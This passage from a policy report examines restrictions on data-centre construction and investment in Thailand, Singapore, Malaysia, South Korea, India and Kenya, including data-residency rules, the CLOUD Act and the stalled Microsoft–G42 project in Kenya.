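Danucha's account is the best evidence on this point, because he was one of the officials presenting the decision and it was not in the government's interest to play down its authority. His account also fits how Thailand approves data centres. Developers get separate permissions from the electricity utilities, the water authorities and local building regulators, and the new board issues none of them. Most likely, the board asked the 49 builders to stop but could in practice hold up the other 117, because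 the agencies under it could delay their permits. Bangkok's governor did this with three applications in the capital. It is unclear how many of the 49 builders stopped work.

The immediate cause was a complaint about a data centre next to a Bangkok hospital. It drew attention to how developers could apply to build data centres as warehouses, which require little scrutiny of power, water or backup fuel. Because some data centres were registered this way, the government also had no reliable count of them. Officials had to gather information from 16 agencies to establish that 35 were running.

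The pause had no fixed end. The board gave four subcommittees a month to draft standards on locations, infrastructure, the environment and economic benefits, so new rules should have been ready in early October. In late October the board had yet to consider one of the drafts, which it planned to do on 27 November. That draft would require data centres to reuse at least 80% of their cooling-tower wastewater each month. Existing data centres would also have to meet the new standards after a transition period.

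Reports of the pause do not name the companies behind the 49 projects, so it is impossible to say which foreign investors it affects. EconoTimes lists three large projects with approval from Thailand's Board of Investment:

| Company | Approved investment | Planned computing load |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 842 billion baht | Not given |
| Skyline | 46 billion baht | 200 MW, in Chachoengsao |
| Bridge Data Centres | 24.6 billion baht | 134 MW, in Chonburi |

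Any of these might be among the 49, among the 117, or outside the pause. Their approval by the Board of Investment does not show which, because the Board grants tax breaks and other privileges, not building permits. Of the 35 data centres running in Thailand, 24 got their permissions without its backing.

This also explains how Thailand could approve large projects while other officials were trying to slow construction. The Board of Investment's job is to attract investment, and in the first half of 2026 it approved 88 AI and data-centre projects worth 886 billion baht, about $27 billion. Nobody was responsible for adding up the power and water these projects would need. The government says it still wants the investment and is not trying to "close the door" (Gao, 2026, *Thailand pauses 49 data center projects*).

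The November rule may be a more serious obstacle for TikTok than the pause. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so large-scale use of American AI chips at the Thai site would probably need a licence under the rule.

### Did Singapore's pause only move data centres?

The link between Singapore's pause and investment in Johor may be less clear than many accounts suggest. Reuters calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the pause and values the benefit at $35 billion. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) gives almost the same sum, more than $34 billion, as the total that large cloud companies have invested in all of Malaysia, and attributes the boom to both AI-driven events abroad and conditions in Malaysia. If Chai is right, Reuters has credited the pause with nearly all of the investment, including investment that had other causes.

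There is no public list of projects proposed in Singapore that shows where each was eventually built and for which customer, though such a list would be the best evidence of displacement. Singapore named the four winners of its 2026 competition but not the losers. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it fits displacement better than the rest.

| Evidence | If the pause moved projects | If they would have come anyway | What happened |
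|---|---|---|---|
| Who went to Johor | Companies already based in Singapore | Mostly newcomers to the region | Many Singapore operators, and global cloud companies |
| Size of sites | Similar to those in Singapore | Whatever the new demand required | Much larger |
| Other cities in the region | Less demand than Johor | Similar demand | Far more empty space in Jakarta and Bangkok |
| After 2022 | Growth slows if Singapore releases enough capacity | Growth continues | Growth sped up, but Singapore released little |

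The strongest evidence that Singapore's pause moved projects across the border comes from the companies that went to Johor. Singapore's trade ministry named Sea, the Singapore company behind the shopping site Shopee, among the firms with data centres on the island. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025) records that Sea later became an anchor tenant at a large data centre in Johor. Microsoft, which won a share of the first Singapore competition, also bought land in Johor for the first time. Both companies knew Singapore well and may have wanted more data centre capacity there than they could get.

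Location matters too. Johor already had cheap land and electricity before 2019, but it had only 10 MW in 2021. Moody's lists the state's closeness to Singapore and use of Singapore's international network links among its attractions. Knight Frank finds only 0.7% of Johor's capacity vacant, compared with 20.5% in Jakarta and 23.3% in Bangkok, so demand is uneven across the region. The gap may be partly because developers in Johor often build for a customer who has already signed.

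The size and timing of DayOne's Johor campus suggest that Singapore's pause may not have pushed it across the border. Singapore's second competition gave each winner 50 MW. The Johor campus has more than nine times that, and there is no evidence that Singapore would ever have allowed a site so large. DayOne began clearing the land almost a year after the pause ended, when ChatGPT was already out and companies everywhere were looking for space for GPUs. The first competition opened only four months before ChatGPT's release, so dates alone cannot separate the effects of Singapore's policy from those of the AI boom.

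Before the pause, Singapore was approving between 150 and 190 MW a year, depending on how much of the 768 MW it approved before the end of 2019. Data centres take years to build, so most of those running today won approval by the end of 2023. At the old pace, Singapore would have approved about 610 to 770 MW between 2020 and 2023, but it awarded 80 MW. The difference, 530 to 690 MW, equals 48–62% of the capacity now running in Johor, which is a rough estimate of how much the restrictions could explain.

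This estimate assumes that all the missing capacity went to Johor, although some probably went to Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, or was never built. It could also be too low, because the AI boom might have pushed Singapore's approvals above the old pace. The conclusion is much firmer for the planned 7,000 MW, because Singapore would have needed at least 36 years to approve that much at its old pace. Most of Johor's future growth must therefore come from demand that Singapore could not have met even without a pause.

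Singapore's pause was meant to limit the strain on the island's land, power and climate targets, so a data centre that moved to Johor still served that purpose. The objection that a pause "only relocates" data centres is stronger against a policy meant to reduce electricity use or emissions worldwide, or to limit how much AI compute exists.

The next few years should provide a better test. Fitch, the credit-rating agency, expects much of the demand that Singapore's 200 MW left unmet to shift to Johor (Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026)). Direct evidence of displacement would be losing bidders announcing similar projects there for the same customers. A slowdown in Johor would be harder to interpret, because either Malaysia's water rules or the American chip licences could cause it.

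Malaysia's tighter rules may be sending projects to Thailand. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters in July that enquiries about Thailand were rising, but an enquiry doesn't commit a company to build, and Johor was still almost full. Thailand's own pause is less likely to move the 49 projects under construction, because their developers have already paid for land and foundations, and waiting a few months costs less than starting again in another country. The 117 applicants still waiting for permission could leave more easily.

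## South Korea and India: data that must stay in the country

The governments of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand restricted data centres because of land, water and power. South Korea and India also have rules about where certain data may go. These rules give a foreign company a reason to run some of its computing locally, but seldom a reason to build a giant campus. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI admitted that its data centres in South Korea were taking longer than expected, but it was also talking to Korean companies about processing users' requests inside the country.

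### What residency rules require

Data-residency rules can cover four things, and many cover only one or two of them.

| Requirement | What the company has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keep the records, or at least a copy, on disks in the country | India's central bank, for payments |
| Processing | Use servers in the country to work on the data | South Korea, for government data |
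| Access | Stop staff or systems abroad from reading or managing the data | South Korea's older cloud rules |
| Encryption keys | Use approved encryption, or let the customer hold the keys | Some European public contracts |

A rule that only governs where data is stored leaves a large gap, because an engineer in California can open a file on a disk in Seoul. Rules on access and encryption keys are meant to close this gap. Encrypted data is unreadable without the key, so whoever holds the key decides who can read it.

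These requirements have little effect on training. A company can train a model in Texas, mostly on public text, and send the finished model to Korea as a file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The model then runs where the users' data is, so the data never has to leave. The main exception is a customer that wants a model trained further on its own restricted records, such as hospital files, but that usually takes far less computing than the original training.

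Stored records take up very little space. India's instant-payment network, UPI, handles more than 20 billion transactions a month. At two kilobytes each, a year's records would come to about 480 terabytes, which would fit in one rack of storage servers.

Inference needs more, but the amount depends on what people use AI for. Suppose 20 million people each send ten requests a day, and each request occupies one GPU for one second. Serving them would take about 2,300 GPUs running around the clock, or about 7,000 if demand in the busiest hour is three times the average. A 16–18 MW site could power and cool 7,000 Blackwell GPUs. If people hand long tasks to AI agents and the average request takes ten times as much computing, the same country would need 160–180 MW, which is still well short of a gigawatt.

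### Stargate Korea

OpenAI announced its Korean partnerships on 1 October 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, met President Lee Jae-myung and the heads of Samsung and SK, the parent groups of the country's two big memory-chip makers. The two chipmakers would aim to produce 900,000 memory wafers a month. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, describes this as a production target, not a binding order.

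The data-centre agreements were even looser. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would "evaluate opportunities" outside the Seoul area with the science ministry, "explore" a data centre with SK Telecom, and "assess" further capacity with three Samsung companies. It had used similar language for Stargate UK two weeks earlier.

In February 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that construction would start in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). But SK Telecom told Reuters that the timing was still under review, and OpenAI said it was still discussing it. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK* reported two sites, in South Jeolla province in the south-west and at Pohang in the south-east. Each would start at 20 MW, with room for 8,000 to 8,700 Blackwell GPUs and their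 cooling, about as many GPUs as OpenAI first proposed for Britain.

On 9 September, Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, told a press conference that the project was taking longer than the company had expected. He said the technology was moving so fast that the data centre OpenAI had imagined in October 2025 was "a little different" from the one it needed now (안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*).

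Kim's reason is plausible. Nvidia's Rubin racks need much more power than its Blackwell racks, so a hall designed for one may not suit the other. But Kim did not say what had changed, and the companies had not published a design for comparison.

Unnamed sources in the Korean press, cited by ServerNews, gave another reason: the companies could not find a site with enough power and water. SK said there had been no progress since the letter of intent. Both explanations could be right, because if OpenAI now wants much more than 20 MW, land that suited the old plan would not suit the new one.

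Another project makes it hard to blame Korea as a whole. SK Telecom is building an AI data centre with Amazon in Ulsan, an industrial city on the south-east coast, and expects to open it in the second half of 2027. SK's chairman said in September that the planned expansion was approaching 900 MW (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). SK can evidently find a site and get permission to build when it has a customer with clear requirements, although land and power may be easier to secure in Ulsan than in the south-west.

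Altman returned to Seoul at the end of October. *알트먼 CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…스타게이트 협력 강화 '기대'* (김, 2026) reports that Jangseong, in South Jeolla, and Pohang were still candidate locations, and that the companies disclosed no investment sum or start date. More than a year after the announcement, the public record shows only memoranda and possible sites.

OpenAI may need Korea's memory chips more than a Korean data centre. SK hynix says firm contracts and negotiations already cover its advanced memory output through 2029, and customers want more than twice what it can supply. Keeping the data-centre plan could help OpenAI stay on good terms with its suppliers and the government, though nobody involved has given this as a reason.

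Kim was more specific about local processing. He said OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about "inference residency", meaning that GPUs in Korea would process Korean users' requests. He also hoped that Korean cloud companies would one day offer OpenAI's models on their own infrastructure. OpenAI already lets some business customers store their data in Korea, and inference residency would add local processing. OpenAI could use existing buildings for this, whether or not the sites at Pohang and Jangseong are built.

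### Selling cloud services to the Korean government

South Korea's general privacy law lets companies send personal data abroad if they meet certain conditions. Cloud companies that serve public bodies face stricter rules. They need a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which has three levels based on how sensitive the data is, and must also pass a check by the National Intelligence Service. In April 2026, the government decided to merge the two into one check under the intelligence service (박 (2026), in *공공 클라우드 보안인증, 국정원 단일체제 일원화*).

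South Korea's old rules made it difficult for American companies to handle sensitive government data, because the whole service had to run on separate equipment in the country. That included the control plane, the system that creates servers, manages accounts and permissions, and configures the network. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run control planes that each serve many countries.

In September the intelligence service circulated a draft that would let companies keep the control plane abroad if software separates it from their other systems. The servers that store and process government data would still have to be in Korea and physically separate from other customers' machines. The service would also accept international certificates for security equipment and the widely used AES encryption standard, for which it now requires Korean approval. 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입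 문턱 낮춘다*, attributes the change to trade friction with the United States and rising demand for AI. The new system should start in the second half of 2027.

Korean cloud companies say they spent heavily to meet the old rules and that foreign rivals should have to do the same. They also warn that if a fault in a control plane abroad brings down a government service, Korean officials may not be able to inspect the system or question the people who run it (한 (2026), in *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나*). This is a strong objection, because a control plane can lock out users or change their permissions even if it never holds their files.

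이데일리's *GPU까지 물리분리?”…국정원 클라우드 보안 개편에 업계·전문가 ‘엇갈린 시선’ [테크 인사이드]* (2026) reports a dispute over whether GPUs must also be physically separate. For AI, this is the most expensive open question. If they must, a provider could not serve ministries from the GPUs it rents to everyone else. It would have to buy a separate set and leave some of them idle at night. That would add chips in Korea, but only as many as the government needs.

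### The power-impact assessment

The rule more likely to affect a large Korean campus is about electricity. Since August 2024 the government has tested a power-impact assessment for new users of 10 MW or more, and permanent rules took effect on 16 November 2026. 이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*, sets out the scoring:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Spare power supply | 25 |
| How easily the network can provide more | 20 |
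| Measures to limit the effect on the grid | 10 |
| The area's self-sufficiency in electricity | 10 |
| Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Fit with power policy | 10 |
| Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Stability of the project | 5 |

Applicants need 70 points, but data centres in the capital region now need 75. The higher threshold also applies to developers who had submitted their assessments but not yet received a result. A site that gets no points on the first two criteria can reach only 55 before bonuses. A project can gain up to 15 points for spreading demand away from crowded areas, or lose up to 15 for concentrating it.

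Most of the capacity was already planned for outside the capital region. During the trial, the assessments covered 28 data centres in the capital region, with 1.9 GW, and 64 in the rest of the country, with 7 GW. Not all of these projects are real. Some developers apply only to sell the site, which the new rules should discourage by forbidding them to transfer a favourable result.

The government is also making construction easier outside the capital region. A special act on AI data centres takes effect on 10 March 2027 and will let developers apply for many permits together. Under a draft decree published in November, AI data centres of up to 50 MW outside the capital region would be exempt from the power assessment (강 (2026), in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*). Officials considered a limit of 100 MW but worried about local grids. Larger sites in special zones would face only the technical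 part of the assessment, and 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026) reports a fast track that would include gigawatt projects.

One weak point is that developers may obtain permits and leave them unused. In September, *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026) found no provision against this in the act or the early draft decree. The ban on transferring results may not help with the smallest projects, because they are exempt and have no result to transfer. The other weak point is a proposal by ten members of the ruling party to require a new local government permit for large AI data centres, on top of the ordinary building permit. *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진* (최, 2026) traces the bill to complaints in Yeongdeungpo, a Seoul district with four data centres and nine more on the way.

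None of this explains the delay to Stargate Korea very well. The government wants data centres outside the capital region, and both of OpenAI's candidate locations are outside it. At 20 MW each, they would also fall under the proposed exemption. The assessment would matter if OpenAI's new plan is for more than 50 MW.

### India's payment rule and privacy law

India has one of the strictest data residency rules for a single industry. In April 2018 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to start storing all data about payments in India only on systems in the country. The bank later explained that a company could process a payment abroad if it brought the data back and deleted the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. For cross-border payments, a copy may also stay abroad.

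In 2021 the central bank stopped American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers in India because they had not complied with the rule. Existing customers could keep using their cards. The ban on Mastercard lasted eleven months.

India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, is more permissive. It allows companies to send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. Early drafts would have made companies keep copies of much personal data in India. The act leaves in place stricter rules for particular industries, such as the one for payments.

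The rules under the Act, issued in November 2025, also let the government name types of personal data that the largest or riskiest data handlers must keep in India, along with records of how that data moves. The main duties start in May 2027. A company planning a data centre therefore has to guess which data the government will name. That uncertainty favours renting some capacity in India now over building a large site in response to the rule.

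### Google, OpenAI and the tax concession

Google announced the largest of these Indian projects in October 2025. With the Indian companies Adani and Airtel as partners, it promised to spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh. The plan includes a gigawatt of data centres and a landing point for undersea cables. The state's investment board approved the project that month, and the state then began providing the land. This put Google well ahead of OpenAI in Korea. But Google's spending plan runs to 2030, and a gigawatt site announced in late 2025 would not normally be running by the end of 2026.

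In India, OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become a customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, taking 100 MW with the possibility of growing to 1 GW. OpenAI said that running its models in India would help it meet customers' data-residency and security requirements. The initial 100 MW is in line with what a large country might need for inference, but local data rules alone would not explain an expansion to 1 GW.

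India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. Without it, a foreign company that serves customers worldwide from servers in India risks an Indian tax claim on part of its global profits. The tax holiday removes that risk for sales to customers abroad if the company uses an Indian data centre. The company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the usual way.

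The Indian business that runs the data centre still pays tax. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company, the tax authorities will accept a profit of 15% on its costs. A business that spends $100 million a year running a centre would then declare $15 million in profit and, at a tax rate of about 25%, owe a little under $4 million.

The tax concession rewards companies for serving foreign customers from data centres in India, whereas the residency rules require them to serve Indian customers from within the country. The government would have had less reason to give up tax revenue if the residency rules were enough to attract gigawatt campuses.

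### Do residency rules attract investment?

Mastercard provides the best evidence that rules requiring data to stay in the country lead companies to build there. In 2019, after India introduced such a rule for payment data, Mastercard announced that it would invest $1 billion in the country over five years, with about a third going to a local processing centre. That third is only about 2% of what Google plans to spend in Visakhapatnam, and Mastercard might have built something in such a large market without the rule.

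Most economic studies find that restrictions on data do harm. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, modelled data rules adopted or proposed by seven economies. It estimated that the rules would reduce domestic investment by 1.4% in India and 0.5% in South Korea. In 2025 the OECD and the World Trade Organization estimated that world output would fall by about 4.5% if every country fully restricted data flows.

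These studies simulate whole economies. They assume that restrictions raise the cost of using data, then calculate the effect on everyone who uses it. A rule can bring in a data centre and still reduce total investment if it makes computing more expensive for thousands of other businesses. The studies do not measure how many megawatts of data centre capacity a rule adds or drives away.

Dublin and Johor are among the places with the most data centres for their size. Dublin serves customers across Europe, helped by EU law that lets data move freely between member states, and Johor grew largely on demand from outside Malaysia. Both would have far fewer customers if every country kept its data at home. Residency rules therefore seem to spread small and medium-sized sites across many countries, while large campuses depend on customers elsewhere being free to send their data there. India's government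 is trying to attract both kinds of site, which works only as long as other governments do not copy its rule on payment data.

### What American courts can still reach

Keeping data in Korea or India does not put it beyond the reach of American law if an American company controls it. This became clear in a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators obtained a warrant for the emails in 2013, but Microsoft refused to comply, arguing that an American warrant did not apply in Ireland, and won on appeal in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide it, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act.

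The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. An American cloud company therefore cannot refuse just because the disk is in Mumbai. The Act can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. Officials still need the usual legal order, which for the contents of messages generally means a warrant from a judge who has seen evidence of a crime.

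A provider may face a conflict if local law forbids the disclosure. The Act gives providers a special right to challenge an order on this ground, but only if the other country has an agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, which also let their police send orders directly to American providers. In other cases, a provider can ask the court to weigh the two countries' interests, but may not succeed. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

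The main technical safeguard cloud companies offer is letting customers hold the encryption keys. The CLOUD Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it cannot read, so an order would produce only encrypted files. This works well for stored records but less well for AI, because a model has to process a request in unencrypted form to answer it. Newer GPUs can decrypt data inside a protected part of the chip designed to keep the operator from seeing it, but customers then have to trust the chip's design and the software around it.

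Some governments instead limit foreign ownership of cloud providers. France's highest cloud-security standard limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together, so American companies have licensed their technology to French-controlled operators. India's 2025 privacy rules let the government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies. Those conditions could force an American provider to break either Indian or American law.

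Korea's draft cloud rules leave this problem mostly unsolved because they would let American companies manage Korean government systems from abroad. Kim hopes to see OpenAI's models run on a Korean company's cloud, which could protect users' data better than a campus run by OpenAI. If the Korean company held the data and OpenAI could not retrieve it, OpenAI would have little to hand over under an American order.

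## Microsoft and G42 in Kenya: power supply and a guarantee the state would not give

India's government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 wanted more direct help and asked the state to promise to pay for a fixed amount of computing every year. Kenya would not promise as much as they wanted, and by May 2026 their $1 billion project had stalled. President William Ruto gave a different reason, saying that powering the data centre would mean switching off half the country. That is roughly true of the full 1,000 MW campus, but the companies planned to start with 100 MW, which Kenya could probably have supplied.

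### The plan for Olkaria

Microsoft and G42 announced the project in May 2024, during Ruto's state visit to Washington. They chose Olkaria, about 100 km north-west of Nairobi, where geothermal power stations run on underground steam. The steam is available day and night, so it suits a data centre better than solar or wind power. Data Center Dynamics reported that the companies hoped to have 100 MW running within two years and might eventually expand to 1 GW. G42 would build the campus, and Microsoft would use it to sell its Azure cloud services across East Africa.

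G42 said in the announcement that it would take the lead in arranging an initial $1 billion. That sum also had to pay for an AI model in Swahili and English, a laboratory for start-ups, training and internet connections. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* gives construction costs of $10 million to over $20 million per megawatt. At those rates, $1 billion would have built at most 100 MW, and the full 1 GW campus would have cost at least $10 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "$1 billion 1-gigawatt data center", combining the price of the first phase with the size of the full campus.

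The companies promised to open within 24 months of signing "definitive agreements", but in Washington they signed only a letter of intent. There is no public sign of the later agreements, so the two years may never have started. Most reports still give May 2026 as the opening date.

Kenya's government welcomed the project and agreed to use the data centre for public services. It also agreed to adopt a "cloud-first" policy, which would encourage state bodies to move their computing to the cloud. At least in the announcement, it did not agree to buy any particular amount of computing.

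### How the project stalled

Kenya's state-run power company had reserved 342 hectares at Olkaria for an industrial park that would include the data centre, but nobody had started building when a reporter visited for Semafor's *Africa's forgotten battleground in the US-China tech war* (2025). Fifteen months after the announcement, Microsoft, G42 and the government were still looking for a business case.

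Officials later said public funding was also a problem. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Kenya's technology ministry sent the Treasury an outline of the project in 2025 to unlock the funding it needed, but the Treasury did not approve it. By August 2025, both sides knew the data centre would not open in May 2026.

Ruto blamed the power supply that November in a speech to Kenyans living in Qatar (Kipkemoi, *Tulikuja na kimbelembele!*, 2025), and again in Nairobi in late April 2026. On 11 May, Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave a different explanation. People familiar with the talks said the two companies wanted the state to promise yearly payments for a set amount of computing, and that negotiations failed because the government could not promise as much as Microsoft wanted.

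### Would it have switched off half the country?

Kenya had 3,192 MW of installed generating capacity in 2025, according to the energy regulator's figures reported in allAfrica's *Kenya Tops East Africa in Power Demand and Renewable Energy Generation* (2025). Peak demand reached a record 2,444 MW in January 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*).

| | First phase, 100 MW | Full campus, 1,000 MW |
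|---|---|---|
| Share of installed capacity (3,192 MW) | 3% | 31% |
| Share of record peak demand (2,444 MW) | 4% | 41% |
| Share of Olkaria's present output (about 950 MW) | 11% | 105% |

Ruto was talking about the full campus. In Qatar he said that one data centre needed 1,000 MW and that the whole country had 2,300 MW. The Standard's *Ruto's claim on data centre power consumption untrue* corrects the second figure to about 3,200 MW, Kenya's installed capacity. He had probably used peak demand by mistake. But peak demand is the better comparison for his argument, because it shows how much electricity people were using and might have to give up. On that measure the data centre's share would be 43%, so "half" is a mild exaggeration.

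Kenya's peak demand rose by 139 MW between 2024 and 2025. The 100 MW first phase would have added about as much demand as nine months of growth at that rate, and the full campus about seven years' worth. Kenya has roughly 750 MW more capacity than it needs at the peak, but the usable margin is smaller because some plants are always under repair and others depend on wind, sun or rain. Even the first phase would therefore have needed planning, though not blackouts across half the country.

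Ruto's account of when he learned the size of the project is also doubtful. Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* quotes him as saying he heard about the 1,000 MW after returning from Washington. But the White House (2024) had described a "1-gigawatt datacenter" in its fact sheet for his visit. G42 had also signed an agreement with a Kenyan developer, EcoCloud, for a 100 MW geothermal data centre that could grow to 1 GW, and Zawya reports that Ruto attended the signing. Although the figure was public, nobody may have explained to him what it meant for the grid.

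Ruto also had a political reason to talk about the largest version of the campus, though that does not make his figures wrong. He faces an election in 2027 and wants Kenya to have 10,000 MW of capacity by 2030, more than three times what it has now. Semafor reports that he used the data centre to justify a controversial plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other projects, partly by selling government assets.

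### How an offtake guarantee works

An offtake guarantee is a promise to buy a fixed amount of a facility's output each year, whether or not the buyer uses it. Developers of power stations have long relied on such promises, because the stations cost a lot to build and lenders want to know who will pay for the electricity. Data centre owners have the same problem, because they must repay their loans on fixed dates but cloud customers usually pay only for what they use.

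The terms Microsoft and G42 proposed are not public, but a made-up example shows what such a promise could involve. Suppose a developer borrows $700 million at 10% interest and repays it in equal instalments over ten years, or about $114 million a year. If the site costs another $50 million a year to run, customers have to pay at least $164 million a year before the owners earn anything. If lenders think private customers will reliably pay only $60 million, they will refuse the loan or charge much more for it. A state promise to buy $110 million of computing a year would cover the remaining $104 million.

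In a large market, the developer would find a private anchor customer instead. At Narvik in Norway, Nscale could show its lenders a contract with Microsoft. In Kenya, Microsoft was itself part of the project and wanted the state to bear much of the risk of having too few customers. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* says that big cloud companies do not normally ask host governments to do this. It attributes the request to Kenya's small business market and to lenders' growing insistence on guaranteed revenue in riskier countries, though this is partly the writer's own interpretation.

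There is good evidence that demand was weak. Semafor reports one forecast that the whole Kenyan data-centre market will triple to $805 million in 2031, still less than the announced cost of this project. Semafor also cites research that Kenyans use ChatGPT at the highest rate in the world, but many cannot pay much for it, and answering short questions takes too little computing to use the capacity of a large campus.

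The companies therefore needed customers from neighbouring countries, but a Ugandan ministry, for example, might not be allowed or willing to keep its records in Kenya. In 2024 the companies proposed a "trusted data zone", in which foreign data stored in Kenya could stay under the law of its home country. Each neighbouring country would still have had to accept the arrangement and then choose to buy.

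### What the guarantee would have cost Kenya

In the example above, Kenya would owe $1.1 billion over ten years, more than the announced cost of the whole package. If its ministries used only $40 million of computing a year, the Treasury would pay $70 million a year for idle servers. The contract would probably be in dollars, while the government collects taxes in shillings. If the shilling lost a fifth of its value against the dollar, the bill would rise by 25% in shillings.

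That is a large commitment for a government short of money. At the time of the announcement, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was lending Kenya $4.4 billion over four years, or $1.1 billion a year. The payments in the example would equal a tenth of that. Young people protested against the government in 2024 and 2025, and Semafor describes protests over the cost of living. A minister would have struggled to defend paying Microsoft for unused computing capacity while cutting other budgets.

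Microsoft wanted more than a promise about Kenya's own purchases. According to Mwanaspoti, it also asked Kenya to bring in neighbouring countries and guarantee that customers would take up the capacity, and to guarantee network connections across the region. A guarantee of other people's purchases is a contingent liability, a debt that the state owes only if something goes wrong. It is tempting because the state pays nothing at signing, but Kenya would have to pay if its neighbours did not buy, and it could not make them buy.

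Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but John Tanui, the senior official in charge of digital policy, gave much the same reasons on the record. He said that customers pay for cloud services according to use, that "market forces" decide some of what Microsoft wanted guaranteed, and that Kenya could not decide for other countries. Tanui disputed that the talks had collapsed but confirmed that the two sides disagreed about guarantees.

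### Which explanation fits better

The evidence supports the financial explanation more strongly, at least for the first phase. The Treasury had withheld its approval in 2025, and the grid could have supplied 100 MW. In April 2026, Microsoft also announced that it would spend $329 million expanding its cloud services in South Africa, which has also had serious power shortages but already has many business customers.

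Smaller data centres in Kenya have also gone ahead. Tech-ish's *Kenya Stalls $1 Billion Microsoft–G42 Data Centre Plan* reports that the Kenyan operator iXAfrica opened a 4.5 MW site in early 2025 and that Oracle chose the company to host its Nairobi cloud region. Airtel's subsidiary Nxtra started building a 44 MW data centre near Nairobi that September, and Digital Realty opened another in the city a year later (allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026)). Tanui said the government had provided power, connections and security for the existing sites, including Oracle's, without making a commercial promise.

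Power may still have mattered more than this suggests. Tanui told Bloomberg that the project's power needs were under discussion, and Mwanaspoti reports that the increase to 1,000 MW had alarmed officials. If Microsoft wanted an assurance, before building anything, that the campus could grow to full size, Kenya's power shortage was an obstacle from the start. Nobody has said whether Microsoft asked for that. Bloomberg also did not report which phase the guarantee was for, though lenders would first need one for the phase they were about to finance.

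The size of the plan contributed to both problems. A smaller campus would need less electricity and a smaller guarantee, and Bloomberg's sources said the companies might scale the project back.

### Neither failed nor withdrawn

The government denies that the project is dead. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said on 9 May that Ruto had been describing the need for more electricity and had not suspended anything (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*). Tanui told Bloomberg that "it is not failed or withdrawn" (ARY News, *Microsoft’s African data center falters on payment demands, Bloomberg News reports*). He later said that talks were continuing and that missing one deadline was normal for a project of this scale. Tolomia (2026), in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*, adds that a separate 60 MW project with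 EcoCloud was still under discussion.

Such statements are easy to make about a project that never got beyond a letter of intent and a reserved piece of land. Kenya loses nothing by keeping the offer open, and Microsoft and G42 would gain little by announcing a cancellation.

In September Microsoft chose a specialist in government relations to lead its East African business, which might help to revive the talks (Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). But on 12 October it reportedly told staff that it was closing the engineering operations of its development centre in Nairobi (Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). The 2024 plan had relied on developers from that centre, which then had 500 employees, to advise Kenyan start-ups. The closure makes a larger Microsoft presence in Kenya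 look less likely, although it does not cancel the data centre.

### What Washington contributed

The American government helped to create the project. G42 said that American and Emirati officials helped write the letter of intent, and a financier involved in the talks told Semafor that the deal "came together in a very geopolitical way". The Biden administration wanted an alternative to Huawei, which Semafor says has built around 70% of Africa's 4G networks. G42 had reason to cooperate because it needed American chips.

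The US government gave the project publicity and a deadline, but apparently no money. The White House fact sheet for the visit lists loans from the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, including about $180 million for Kenyan student housing and $51 million for a company that sells smartphones on credit. Its entry on the data centre mentions no American loan or guarantee. The fact sheet also called for help for countries whose debts prevent them from investing in their own development, but two years later the companies' main request was for Kenya to take on another long-term obligation.

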